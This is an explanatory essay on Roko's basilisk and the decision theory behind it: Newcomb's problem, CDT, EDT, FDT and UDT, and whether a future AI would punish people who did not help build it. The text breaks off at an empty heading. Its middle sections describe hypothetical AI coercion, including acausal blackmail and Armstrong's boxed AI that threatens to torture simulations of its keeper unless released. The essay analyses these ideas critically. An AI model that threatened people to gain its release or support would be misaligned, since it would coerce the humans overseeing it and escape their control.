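# How a future AI might treat people who anticipated it: the decision-theoretic arguments

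## How could an AI that does not exist yet matter to a choice made today?

Roko's basilisk and related thought experiments concern an artificial intelligence that nobody has built yet and the people who think about it beforehand. In them, a person believes she can foresee that the AI would one day treat her well or badly depending on whether she helped create it, and this seems to give her a reason to help now. In 2010 Roko, a user of the community blog LessWrong, posted the best-known version, which involves a threat of punishment. Other versions involve rewards, or bargains between agents who never meet. The arguments belong to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty, and draw on problems that philosophers have disputed since 1969.

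The person choosing today acts on a prediction of what the AI will do, so no version of the argument requires the AI to affect the past. LessWrong's account of the episode reduces the idea to two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives first and Bob comes later. Bob is an algorithm that gives Alice things she likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice knows Bob's source code, so she can work out what he will do before anyone has switched him on. If she is certain that someone eventually will, she has a reason to leave the money.

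Frost doesn't depend on what gardeners expect, but Bob's behavior might depend on what people expect of him. If he chooses how to behave, he might adopt a rule of rewarding and punishing because people like Alice could foresee it. Alice is an *anticipator*, someone who considers, before an AI exists, how it might later treat her. *Helping* means spending money or effort to bring the AI about or make it arrive sooner. Alice predicts Bob's *policy*, a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation it might meet.

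Much of what people might do with a future AI in mind is ordinary prudence and doesn't depend on these decision-theoretic arguments. If an AI will keep records of who supported it and will still need supporters, it has a causal reason to reward past supporters, because potential new ones are watching. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a similar causal incentive, in which an AI far stronger than humanity might still hold back from taking everything because unrestrained predation makes people flee and so reduces what it can take later. Anyone who expects such an AI can sensibly try to stay on good terms with it.

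Those incentives disappear once the AI exists, is secure, and can no longer change anyone's behaviour by how it treats Alice. It may remember exactly what she did, but the memory alone is not a reason to act. Would it still reward or punish her? Carrying out a threat or promise after the behaviour it was meant to influence is past is called *follow-through*, and an influence that works only because someone predicted the follow-through is *acausal*. Whether such an influence is possible depends on how two agents should choose when one can predict the other.

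### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed the standard test case in print in 1969. In the version used in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a person stands before a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor, right in 99% of earlier cases, put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the person would take that box alone. She has already left when the person chooses.

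| | The opaque box holds the million | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the expected utility to be maximised as E(U | A = a), where a is the act the agent does. Given that she takes one box, there is a 99% chance that the million is there, so her expected utility is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she takes both, the chance is 1%, so it is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. A follower of EDT therefore takes one box.

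*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. Sjölander writes this as E(U(a)), the expected utility if something from outside set the act to a and left alone everything that the act does not influence, including the contents of the opaque box. Let p be the probability that this box holds $1,000,000. Taking only the opaque box yields p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, whatever p is, so a follower of CDT takes both. A good predictor will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so followers of CDT usually get only $1,000.

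The predictor need not be nearly infallible, because with these sums the two theories lead to different choices once she is right more than 50.05% of the time. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, builds on this by describing set-ups that someone could run with present technology, in which the predictor uses statistical patterns among people. He argues that one should take both boxes in these cases. He thinks near-perfect prediction is possible only if the predictor simulates the person's thoughts. If that simulation is conscious, someone deliberating in front of the boxes cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation, and the simulation's choice does cause the box to be full or empty. In that case, even CDT favours taking one box. On Neal's analysis, the right choice therefore depends on how the prediction is made as well as how accurate it is. He also observes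 that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus.

EDT has its own difficulty, the smoking lesion problem. Imagine a world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion both makes people want to smoke and gives them cancer. A follower of plain EDT abstains because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, even though abstaining has no effect on the lesion. A follower of CDT smokes. Refined versions of EDT avoid this result, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that followers of those versions also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

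### The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

In a prisoner's dilemma two players separately choose to cooperate or to defect. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| She defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Now suppose the players are exact copies of each other, deterministic agents that run the same decision procedure on the same information. Both know they are copies, but they cannot communicate.

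Under CDT this changes nothing. If p is the probability that the copy cooperates, cooperating yields 2p and defecting yields 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 for every p, so both copies defect and each gets 1. A follower of EDT treats her own choice as conclusive evidence of the copy's, so she compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection and cooperates. She would still cooperate if the other player made the same choice only 90% of the time, because her expected payoff, given her choice, would be 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

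David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is the same as Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice replacing the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares show the similarity by using the four amounts from the table of boxes above as payoffs. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

Software can meet an exact copy of itself, which people rarely do. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli note in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) that anyone who holds a program's code or a model's weights can duplicate or inspect them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) poses the dilemma for an AI agent with conclusive proof that its opponent is a perfect copy. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) adds that several AI agents may use the same module to make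 their decisions, so nobody should assume their choices are independent.

An anticipator and a future AI are plainly not copies of each other, so applying the reasoning to them requires a substitute for the copy. LessWrong's account uses an accurate mental model, on the grounds that Alice in effect has a copy of Bob's source code in her head to the extent that she models him accurately. The argument therefore depends heavily on how accurately the anticipator models the AI.

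### Choosing the output of a procedure

Some decision theorists want a theory that recommends taking one box, cooperating with the copy, and smoking in the lesion case. Their proposals, called *logical decision theories*, share the idea that an agent should treat her choice as the output of a procedure that others may also run or predict.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain how two outputs can be linked without either affecting the other, using two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both work out 6288 + 1048. Both show 7336, and it would be a mistake to imagine one showing a different number while the other stayed the same and both worked properly, because both displays depend on the same sum. In the copy prisoner's dilemma, the two players likewise depend on the same procedure. If it outputs "cooperate", each gets 2, and if it outputs "defect", each gets 1, so it should output "cooperate".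 Defection looks attractive under CDT because of the case in which one copy defects while the other cooperates, but that case cannot occur.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of the person's procedure but does not run it herself. When the person imagines her procedure yielding "both boxes", she should therefore imagine that the predictor foresaw this and probably left the opaque box empty. Her expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, just as under EDT. The views differ in the lesion case, where the agent smokes because a lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so cancer does not depend on what her procedure outputs.

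Three versions of the idea recur in the literature:

- *Timeless decision theory* (TDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, developed, is the view that one should decide as if determining the output of the abstract computation one implements, after taking into account what one has observed.
- *Updateless decision theory* (UDT), from the cryptographer Wei Dai, is the view that one should choose the best policy as if one had not yet made any observation, and then do what that policy prescribes for the situation at hand.
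- *Functional decision theory* (FDT), the most recent of the three, is a more general statement of the idea behind TDT and UDT, on which one asks which output of one's decision function would have the best results wherever anyone computes or predicts that function.

According to the Alignment Forum's *Timeless decision theory*, Dai meant UDT to stay closer to EDT than to CDT, and he declined to co-author the FDT paper because it leaned toward CDT.

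The theory also has a gap, which its proponents acknowledge. To compare two outputs, the agent must imagine her procedure yielding a result that it does not yield, which is rather like imagining that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Nobody has a general method for working out what else would then be different. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we cannot yet say, even in principle, how a follower of FDT could find out what she needs to know. It is obvious enough what else would be different in the case of an exact copy, but not in the case of a person's rough idea of a machine that nobody has designed.

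### Parfit's hitchhiker and precommitment

The philosopher Derek Parfit's case adds time, which is essential to the arguments about future AI. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay him $1,000 from a cash machine once they arrive. The driver cannot enforce payment but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

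Once she is in the city, paying has no good effects for her, so under CDT she keeps the money. She also keeps it under EDT, because she already knows she is safe and paying would be evidence only that she is $1,000 poorer. If she can foresee this while still in the desert, she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave her there. If the driver misjudges one in a hundred travellers of either kind, a traveller who would pay expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while one who would not pay expects to lose $990,000.

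She could escape through *precommitment*, binding herself in advance to an act she might not want to perform later. Followers of CDT and EDT would both sign an enforceable contract if offered one in the desert. A follower of UDT or FDT gets the same result without a contract, because she judges the policy of paying on arrival to be much better than the policy of not paying, and so she pays when she arrives.

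| | Newcomb's problem | Copy prisoner's dilemma | Hitchhiker, once in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Takes both boxes | Defects | Keeps the money |
| EDT | Takes one box | Cooperates | Keeps the money |
| UDT and FDT | Takes one box | Cooperates | Pays |

For a CDT agent, the value of a precommitment depends on when the agent makes it. Soares and Fallenstein consider a CDT agent that can rewrite its own code and is about to play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. It would rewrite itself to cooperate before being copied, because the copy would inherit the change, but not afterward, because changing itself would no longer change the copy. An anticipator makes her prediction before the AI exists, so no commitment the AI later makes can cause that prediction.

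Yudkowsky and Soares treat the question of whether to pay in the city as equivalent to a Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the person can see the million before she chooses. They think she should still leave the $1,000 behind, because people who do so almost always find the million there. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the rational choice is to take both boxes, because doing so guarantees $1,000 more. He accepts that people who take one box tend to end up rich, but holds that some situations reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards people for the act it predicts, whatever their reasoning, and that anyone can perform that act.

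A harsher case, known as Bomb, appears in *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*. The last person in the universe must take one of two boxes. She can see a live bomb in the left one, while the right one is safe but costs a small fee. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because he predicted that she would choose right. Had he predicted left, there would have been no bomb. Under FDT she should take the left box, because a person with that policy almost never meets a bomb and never pays the fee. But she has met one, and many readers find it absurd that she should die for a policy that benefits her only in situations she is not in. The same difficulty applies to any agent that acts on a policy when it is too late for the policy to help, such as an AI that punished someone for a choice made before the AI existed.

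### An example with four numbers

A small example helps compare the arguments about future AI on equal terms. It involves one anticipator and one AI. The anticipator first chooses whether to help, and no message passes between them. Later the AI exists, knows what she did, and either punishes her or leaves her alone. Helping lowers her payoff by 1, and being punished lowers it by 100. Her help raises the AI's payoff by 10, and punishing her lowers it by 1.

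| What happens | Result for her | Result for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| She helps, and the AI leaves her alone | −1 | 10 |
| She helps, and the AI punishes her | −101 | 9 |
| She does not help, and the AI leaves her alone | 0 | 0 |
| She does not help, and the AI punishes her | −100 | −1 |

The numbers are illustrative. They represent only two assumptions, that punishment is far worse for her than helping and that the AI gains more from her help than it loses by punishing her. Her numbers and the AI's are on separate scales, so the AI's 10 is not ten times her 1. In this example, an *acausal threat* is an unannounced policy of punishing her if she foresaw the AI and did not help, and otherwise leaving her alone. She can know of the policy only by predicting it. The example does not specify how likely the AI is to exist, how well she can predict its policy, or which decision theory either of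 them follows.

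## What exactly did Roko argue in 2010?

Roko wrote about people who already gave money to reduce *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster. They are a much smaller group than in the previous example, where the threat could fall on anyone who foresees the AI. On 22 July 2010 he published a piece on LessWrong about the guilt donors feel when their giving leaves less for the people they love. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, some donors to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, LessWrong's parent organisation, had partners who threatened to leave them over the money. Roko was an intern at the Institute at the time.

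The next day he posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", which contains the argument now called Roko's basilisk. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours, so later writers have worked from copies. The anthropologist Beth Singler, for example, cites RationalWiki's copy in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018).

### The donors and the lottery ticket

Roko considered what might follow a "positive singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence that turns out well for humanity and leaves one benevolent AI in charge. Roko wrote that this AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but gave less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing them. Donors who foresaw this would give more, making the good outcome more likely. People who had ignored the problem would live in plenty, while a significant fraction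 of the donors, "say, the least generous half", would live in hell.

The benevolent AI Roko had in mind would follow *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), a goal Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, and do what humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better. Yudkowsky later called the proposal obsolete, but in 2010 people still discussed it as a plan. An AI with this goal would count each day before its arrival as a loss, which RationalWiki puts at more than 150,000 deaths a day. If threatening a thousand donors would make the AI arrive one day sooner, an AI that simply adds up lives would ruin a thousand to save 150,000. Roko conceded that the punishment would be unjust, but called it "oh-so-very utilitarian".

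The threat depends on the AI's decision theory as well as its goal. Roko wrote that CEV might behave this way if it were an acausal decision-maker, meaning that it would follow a theory such as TDT or UDT and take into account that people had predicted it. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had already written on LessWrong in March 2010 about "acausal blackmail" as an implication of TDT, and RationalWiki reports that people at the institute were discussing something like the basilisk by July.

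Roko's way out for donors relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every physically possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. He proposed that a donor firmly precommit to giving all her lottery winnings to AI research, then buy a ticket. Some version of her would win and donate the money, so she would have kept her side of the bargain for the price of a ticket. The scheme also involved *acausal trade* with unfriendly AIs in other branches. In such a trade, agents who cannot communicate each act on a prediction of what the other does in return. Roko answered "sure" when a commenter asked whether he was really doing all this.

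The AI would have no obvious reason to accept the ticket. Suppose the ticket costs $2 and has one chance in 100 million of winning $100 million. Averaged over all the branches, it brings AI research $1. An AI that cares how much research people fund gains no more from this than from an ordinary $1 donation, so it has no reason to treat the buyer as someone who gave everything. The trick works only if the AI asks whether the donor gave everything in at least one branch, and an AI that wants to be built sooner has no obvious use for that test.

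### An objection to building the AI

Roko did not want anyone to build the AI he described. In the comments, he said he wanted to replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". When another commenter pointed out that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates rather than donations, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

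Roko argued that if people build an AI on CEV and it reasons acausally, it will torment some of the people who worked to bring it about. He thought this intolerable and concluded that nobody should build such an AI. Many retellings keep this prediction but assume that the AI is coming anyway, which turns a warning against building it into advice to help. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* presents Roko as asking what we should do if we are certain that AI will become all-powerful. In its version, if we help, we guarantee our own obsolescence, and if we don't, the AI might punish us for eternity. In the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, a programmer decides to work on an AI, reasoning that the machines will punish everyone who didn't help them. RationalWiki likewise presents the argument as a reason to support AI development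 financially.

The reversed reading has some basis in the post. Roko wrote that a donor might respond to the threat by giving even more, and his lottery ticket advice is meant for someone who wants to satisfy the AI. A donor who can't stop other people from building it still has to decide what to do herself. But when it came to which AI people should build, Roko clearly argued for dropping CEV.

The weakest step in Roko's case against CEV is the assumption that it would be utilitarian in this way. Under CEV, the AI would do what better-informed people would want, and they might well object to it torturing its own supporters, even to save lives. Yudkowsky said that the probability of a friendly AI torturing people who had not helped it was roughly zero, and that he would build a different AI if he expected a design to do so. If he is right about what people would want, Roko's objection to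 CEV fails. Some later versions of the basilisk avoid this difficulty by replacing CEV with a plain desire to exist. That makes the AI's cruelty easier to believe, but the argument is then no longer an objection to Yudkowsky's proposal.

### The argument in seven premises

In the form that people now usually discuss, the argument needs all of the following:

1. An AI of the relevant kind will exist.
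2. It will want to have existed sooner, or to have been more likely to exist.
3. It will be able to identify people who lived before it, or to reconstruct them.
4. What it does to a reconstruction will matter to the original person.
5. People can predict its policy before it exists.
6. Predicting the policy makes some of them help more than they otherwise would.
7. The help it gains this way is worth the cost of punishing people.

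*Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) identifies at least four premises that are nearly unique to the LessWrong community. RationalWiki has a longer list and adds that every extra condition makes a story less probable, even when it makes the story more gripping. The seven premises above depend on one another. For example, if nobody can predict the AI's policy, the threat won't persuade anyone to help, so punishing people isn't worthwhile. If the premises were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. At 50% each, it would be below 1%. But a low probability doesn't settle what to do if the punishment is terrible enough, which is why people compare the argument to Pascal's wager.

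### What Roko wrote and what others added

*I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a blog post that treats the whole idea with contempt, notes that many versions are in circulation. Comparing them with the 2010 passage shows where they added to it.

In Roko's argument, the AI exists only if a positive singularity occurs. RationalWiki, however, describes the AI as "hypothetical, but inevitable", and The Conversation treats its arrival as certain. A few months after the post, Roko wrote that he wished he had never learned about these ideas, and put the probability of the harm he feared at something like 1 in 500.

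Retellings have also enlarged the threatened group. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* quotes the sentence about donors correctly, then extends the threat to anyone who knew about the future AI and failed to act. Other retellings limit it to people who have heard the argument, so that hearing it puts someone in danger. In Roko's version, a donor needed only to know about existential risk to be threatened. He added that the AI would be "even more likely" to want to punish a donor who took the possibility of punishment into account, since someone who had thought about the AI was better placed to simulate it. Commenters then complained that reading the post had put them at greater risk. Retellings that limit the threat to people who know the argument therefore exaggerate something Roko did say.

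Adding simulated torture is a larger change to Roko's argument. The sentences in which Roko states the threat mention neither simulations nor torture. They describe a "living hell" for people who were working on existential risk in 2010. The most natural reading is that this happens to those same people, still alive after the singularity. In RationalWiki's summary of the post, the AI simulates donors to predict what they will do, then punishes the simulations to influence the originals. Only versions like this need the premise that punishing a reconstruction matters to the original person.

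Roko did offer some evidence that such predictions affect people. He reported that one person at the institute was so worried about punishment by a CEV-based AI that they had nightmares. But fear doesn't necessarily lead to donations. Roko's AI spares people who ignore existential risk, so anyone who foresaw its policy would have a good reason to keep their friends away from the subject. The threat could easily drive away more supporters than it attracted.

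### The source-code version

The Alice and Bob version leaves out the donors, CEV and the simulations. It keeps only Bob's rule of treating Alice well if she left him money and badly if she did not.

Whether Bob can have such a rule depends on his decision theory. If he follows CDT, he regards Alice's decision as past and independent of his own, so he won't spend anything to reward or punish it. Alice can read this in his code, so she keeps her money. If he follows TDT or UDT, he can reason that his procedure runs twice, first in Alice's head and later on his own hardware, like the two calculators that work out the same sum. If the procedure outputs "punish", Alice has already seen that output and had a reason to pay. This seems to give Bob some influence over a choice she made before he existed. It is less clear whether he should still punish Alice if she saw all this and kept her money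 anyway.

The example is persuasive largely because it assumes that Alice is certain Bob will exist and knows his code exactly. A person in 2010 had only a vague idea of what a superintelligence might be like. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to put themselves in Alice's position even if they tried. RationalWiki compares the attempt to an ant trying to model a human.

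### Could the AI punish someone who has died?

If the AI arrives within a donor's lifetime, it only has to find her, and bank records would show what she gave. If she has died, it would have to rebuild her mind from whatever traces remain. RationalWiki objects that an accurate reconstruction would take an enormous amount of data that no longer exists and that nobody could recover without reversing entropy, the tendency of physical systems to become more disordered.

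If a woman's letters, photographs and bank records settled everything about her mind except 100 independent yes-or-no facts, about 10³⁰ (2¹⁰⁰) different minds would fit the records equally well. The AI could build any of them, but it couldn't tell which was hers. A real person surely leaves far more than 100 such facts unrecorded.

Even a perfect copy of a person might not be that person. Yudkowsky holds that a mind is a pattern of information that could run on other hardware, and that every instance of the pattern is equally the person, with none of them the original. Someone who accepts this should fear harm to an exact copy as much as harm to herself. But the view covers only exact copies, so it doesn't imply that a mind assembled from sparse records and guesswork is the same person. Even an exact copy would start having different experiences as soon as the punishment began, and RationalWiki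 questions whether it would still count as a copy.

RationalWiki also argues that if you reject Yudkowsky's view, the punishment becomes irrelevant to you and the AI has no reason to inflict it. This doesn't follow, because people care about others as well as themselves. Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong commenter, imagined an AI called Egbert that will torture puppies unless a man named Tom buys the complete works of Robert Sheckley. The threat might move Tom even though he is not the one who would be tortured. Roko's argument requires that the anticipator care about the reconstruction, whether or not it is her.

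Whether she has a reason to help then depends on how much she cares about the copy. In the example with four numbers, she loses 1 by helping and 100 by being punished. Suppose the punishment would fall on a copy, and she gives its suffering a weight w relative to her own. Even if she were certain that the copy would be punished if she didn't help and left alone if she did, she would have a reason to help only if 100w were greater than 1. A person who cares about a rough copy of herself less than a hundredth as much as she cares about herself can therefore ignore the threat.

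Reconstruction also weakens the AI's motive. The AI was supposed to want to exist sooner because people were dying every day without it. But RationalWiki points out that if it can reconstruct donors well enough to punish them, it should also be able to reconstruct the people who died before it existed. Their deaths would then not be permanent, and it would have much less reason to hurry. Some motive would remain, because if humanity died out before building the AI, no one would be reconstructed, and Roko's passage is mostly about making a good outcome more likely.

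### "You might already be the copy"

A well-known reply to doubts about personal identity is that the person having them may herself be a simulation. Roko's post doesn't use this reply, though people often attribute it to him. Armstrong introduced it in February 2010 in the LessWrong post "The AI in a box boxes you". In his scenario, an AI confined to a computer tells its keeper that it will simulate her many times and torture the simulations unless she lets it out. She has no obvious way to tell whether she is one of them.

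Suppose an AI runs 999 copies of her, who can't tell that they are copies. Then 999 of the 1,000 people with her experiences are simulated, so by the simplest way of counting, she has a 99.9% chance of being a copy. That figure assumes that the AI exists and makes the copies. If there is only a 1% chance of that, her chance of being a copy is just under 1%.

The reply does avoid the question of identity. If she is the copy, she herself will be punished, so she doesn't need a theory about what makes two instances the same person. The copy doesn't even have to be accurate, because she can't compare herself with the original. But the AI needs an accurate copy. The AI already exists, so a copy's decision to help can't bring it about. Her decision is useful only if it matches what the original did, and a crude copy's decision is poor evidence of that. An AI that can make only crude copies might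 frighten people who believe in it, but it would gain nothing by running the copies.

RationalWiki notes that the AI also could not prove that it wasn't in a simulation run by a more powerful AI, perhaps as a test of whether it would torture people. If a donor should take this possibility seriously, so should the AI, which has a lot to lose by failing the test.

### Where the objections apply

Most of the objections that people have raised since 2010 attack one premise and leave the others standing.

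| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| The AI will exist | It is one of countless possible AIs, and another might punish people for helping this one |
| It will want to have existed sooner | If it can reconstruct the dead, it has less reason to hurry |
| It can identify or reconstruct past people | Most of the information about them is gone |
| Punishing a reconstruction matters to the original | The copy is somebody else |
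| People can predict its policy | No human can model a superintelligence in enough detail |
| Prediction makes people help | They can refuse to respond to threats, or turn against the AI |
| Punishment is worth its cost | Once the AI exists, punishing people gains it nothing |

Roko came to accept the objection about rival AIs, and made it himself in 2020. The novelist Charles Stross has questioned something the seven premises take for granted, that one person's help makes a noticeable difference. If the AI develops by repeatedly improving a much simpler program, people alive today have only a very indirect part in its existence. Stross compares punishing them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee what her descendants would do. In the example with four numbers, the AI gained 10 from the person's help and lost 1 by punishing her. If Stross is right, the 10 should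 be close to zero for nearly everyone, so the AI would lose more by punishing an ordinary person than it gained from the threat, even if the threat worked perfectly.

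## Once it existed, would the AI have a reason to punish anyone?

Suppose the AI now exists, nothing threatens it, and its records show that a woman foresaw it and did nothing to help. In the example with four numbers, it gets 0 if it leaves her alone and −1 if it punishes her. It can no longer get the 10 her help would have brought, because she withheld that help years ago. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk argument is that an AI would spend resources and gain nothing by carrying out the threat.

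He didn't think this objection settled the matter. It works under CDT, but he pointed out that most challenges to the CDT view of the prisoner's dilemma also apply to it. Anyone who thinks two copies should cooperate has to explain why the AI shouldn't treat the woman's choice as depending on its own.

### Her choice is already made

Like Bob in the source-code version, an AI that follows CDT has no reason to punish a past choice, even if it has lost its records. Let q be the probability that she helped. If the AI leaves her alone, its expected payoff is 10q. If it punishes her for not helping, its expected payoff is 10q − (1 − q). Punishing doesn't change q, so it is the worse option unless q = 1, when the two payoffs are equal because there is nobody to punish.

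Yudkowsky and Soares point out that, by the standards of CDT, an agent that can rewrite its own code should change only how it handles future dilemmas and carry on as before in any that are already under way. This qualifies the common assumption that a superintelligence would work out a better decision theory for itself. An AI that started with CDT and improved itself on that basis might follow through on threats to people who studied it after the rewrite, but it would leave alone those who studied it before.

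EDT looks more promising for the threat, since a follower of EDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem. If the AI doesn't yet know what the woman did, its own decision to punish non-helpers might be evidence that she expected this and helped. Once it knows what she did, its decision gives it no further evidence about that. If she didn't help, punishing her would only leave the AI 1 worse off. MacDermott and colleagues give the same explanation for why followers of EDT take both boxes when the boxes are transparent.

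A follower of EDT might therefore prefer not to look. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that such an agent would pay for a blindfold before facing the transparent boxes. Similarly, before opening any records, an AI could build a device that punishes whoever turns out not to have helped. But it would have to stay ignorant of a great deal. It would presumably know when it came into existence and who built it. If its makers had trained it on human writing, it would also know that people had discussed this threat and roughly how they had responded. By the time it could build the device, it would probably know too much for the decision to count as good news.

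### Judging the policy instead of the act

The theories that can favour punishing her are *updateless*, meaning that the agent doesn't take what it has observed as settled before it chooses. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes how any theory that does take observations as settled can be given an updateless version, which recommends the choices that one's past self would have agreed to commit to. MacDermott and colleagues find that making a theory updateless requires both choosing a rule for responding to observations, instead of a single act, and evaluating that rule without assuming that the agent has made any particular observation.

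With the transparent boxes and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, a person whose rule is to leave the $1,000 behind whenever she sees the million expects $990,010, while a person whose rule is to take both boxes expects $11,000. In the same way, an updateless AI that knows the woman didn't help would judge a policy of punishing non-helpers by its results among people who might foresee it.

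The recipe is hard to apply to an AI that didn't exist when the anticipator made her choice, because it has no past self who could have committed to anything. It has to reason from a standpoint it never occupied. Whether it can do so depends on how it thinks her prediction is connected to its policy. For example, according to MacDermott and colleagues, an agent that follows an updateless version of CDT leaves the $1,000 behind but still defects against an exact copy of itself. This is because the agent's rule causes the predictor's forecast but has no effect on the copy's rule. The anticipator is like the copy, since she formed her expectation before the AI had a rule that could influence anything. An AI that follows updateless CDT would therefore leave her alone too.

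MacDermott and colleagues compare six theories on the two problems in the middle columns of this table. The last column applies each theory to an AI that knows the anticipator didn't help.

| Theory | Sees the million in a transparent box | Plays against an exact copy | Would the AI punish her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Takes both boxes | Defects | No |
| EDT | Takes both boxes | Cooperates | No |
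| FDT that takes observations as settled | Takes both boxes | Cooperates | No |
| Updateless CDT | Takes one box | Defects | No |
| Updateless EDT | Takes one box | Cooperates | If the policy pays |
| FDT | Takes one box | Cooperates | If the policy pays |

UDT belongs with the theories in the last two rows, although MacDermott and colleagues note that UDT and FDT are hard to compare because neither has a formal definition.

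Even under these theories, punishing her is harder to justify than paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem. The traveller pays after her policy has saved her life, whereas the AI punishes only when its policy has failed, because it never has to punish anyone who helped. Each person it punishes either didn't foresee the threat accurately or foresaw it and refused. The AI is therefore more like the person facing the bomb, although policy failures are rare in that problem and might not be for the AI.

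### Does timeless decision theory qualify?

Roko's argument drew on TDT, but it isn't clear that a follower of TDT would punish anyone. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a summary of the theory, Yudkowsky claims that TDT gives the right answer in the hitchhiker problem if the problem is set up correctly. The traveller in the city can see that the driver picked her up, but she still reasons that he would not have done so if her computation had yielded "don't pay".

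The AI could try the same reasoning. If its computation had produced "leave her alone", the woman would have been less likely to help. But she didn't help. The AI can see a benefit in punishing her only if it gives weight to a possibility it knows did not happen, and TDT may not allow this.

A thought experiment called *counterfactual mugging* tests this point. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it gives $10,000 to anyone it predicts would have paid $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks the agent for $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Now that the agent has seen the coin, paying only makes it $100 poorer.

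A follower of UDT pays. Even people who knew TDT well were unsure whether a follower of that theory does. In the discussion *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?*, one commenter replied that TDT is underspecified. The commenter said that Vladimir Nesov, who had worked on updateless theories, claimed TDT could be set up by hand to pay, and that others were sceptical.

The AI's case falls between the hitchhiker case, where the driver's decision depends on the agent's computation, and the coin case, where the result does not. TDT might favour punishing the woman if the AI treats her choice as dependent on its own computation, like the driver's decision. If the AI instead treats her choice as a fact it has learned, like the result of the coin toss, punishing her leaves the AI worse off by 1 and brings no benefit.

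Yudkowsky's summary doesn't settle which treatment is right. One gap he acknowledges concerns computations that reason abstractly about other computations without simulating them exactly, which is a fair description of a person thinking about a future AI. Another is the question of who acts first when two such agents negotiate. Roko's mention of UDT was better supported.

### Kavka's toxin puzzle

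The AI benefits if people expected to be punished, but actually punishing them uses resources. In 1983, the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a puzzle in which forming an intention is useful but acting on it is not. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You will receive the money in the morning, hours before it is time to drink, and you are free to change your mind.

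Suppose a person values the money at 100 and the illness at −10. Intending to drink and then not drinking would be worth 100 to her, while intending to drink and then drinking would be worth 90. Kavka thought a rational person could get neither, because she knows she will have no reason to drink once the money is in her account, and she can't intend to do something she knows she won't do. David Gauthier, another philosopher, disagreed. He thought she could rationally form the intention, and that the rational choice the next day would then be whichever action made her life go best while staying true to that intention, which means drinking the toxin.

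The puzzle grew out of Kavka's work on nuclear deterrence. A government may be safer if it intends to retaliate against an attack, even though retaliating would do it no good once the missiles had landed. The AI resembles that government, except that it had no intentions when its targets were deciding what to do. Gauthier's answer depends on keeping a commitment one has made, and the AI has made none. On Kavka's view, the AI couldn't rationally intend to punish anyone, and an anticipator who understood this wouldn't expect to be punished.

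The remaining argument, the updateless one, works only if the woman's behaviour depended on what the AI would really do. It doesn't require an earlier intention.

### What a policy of punishing is worth

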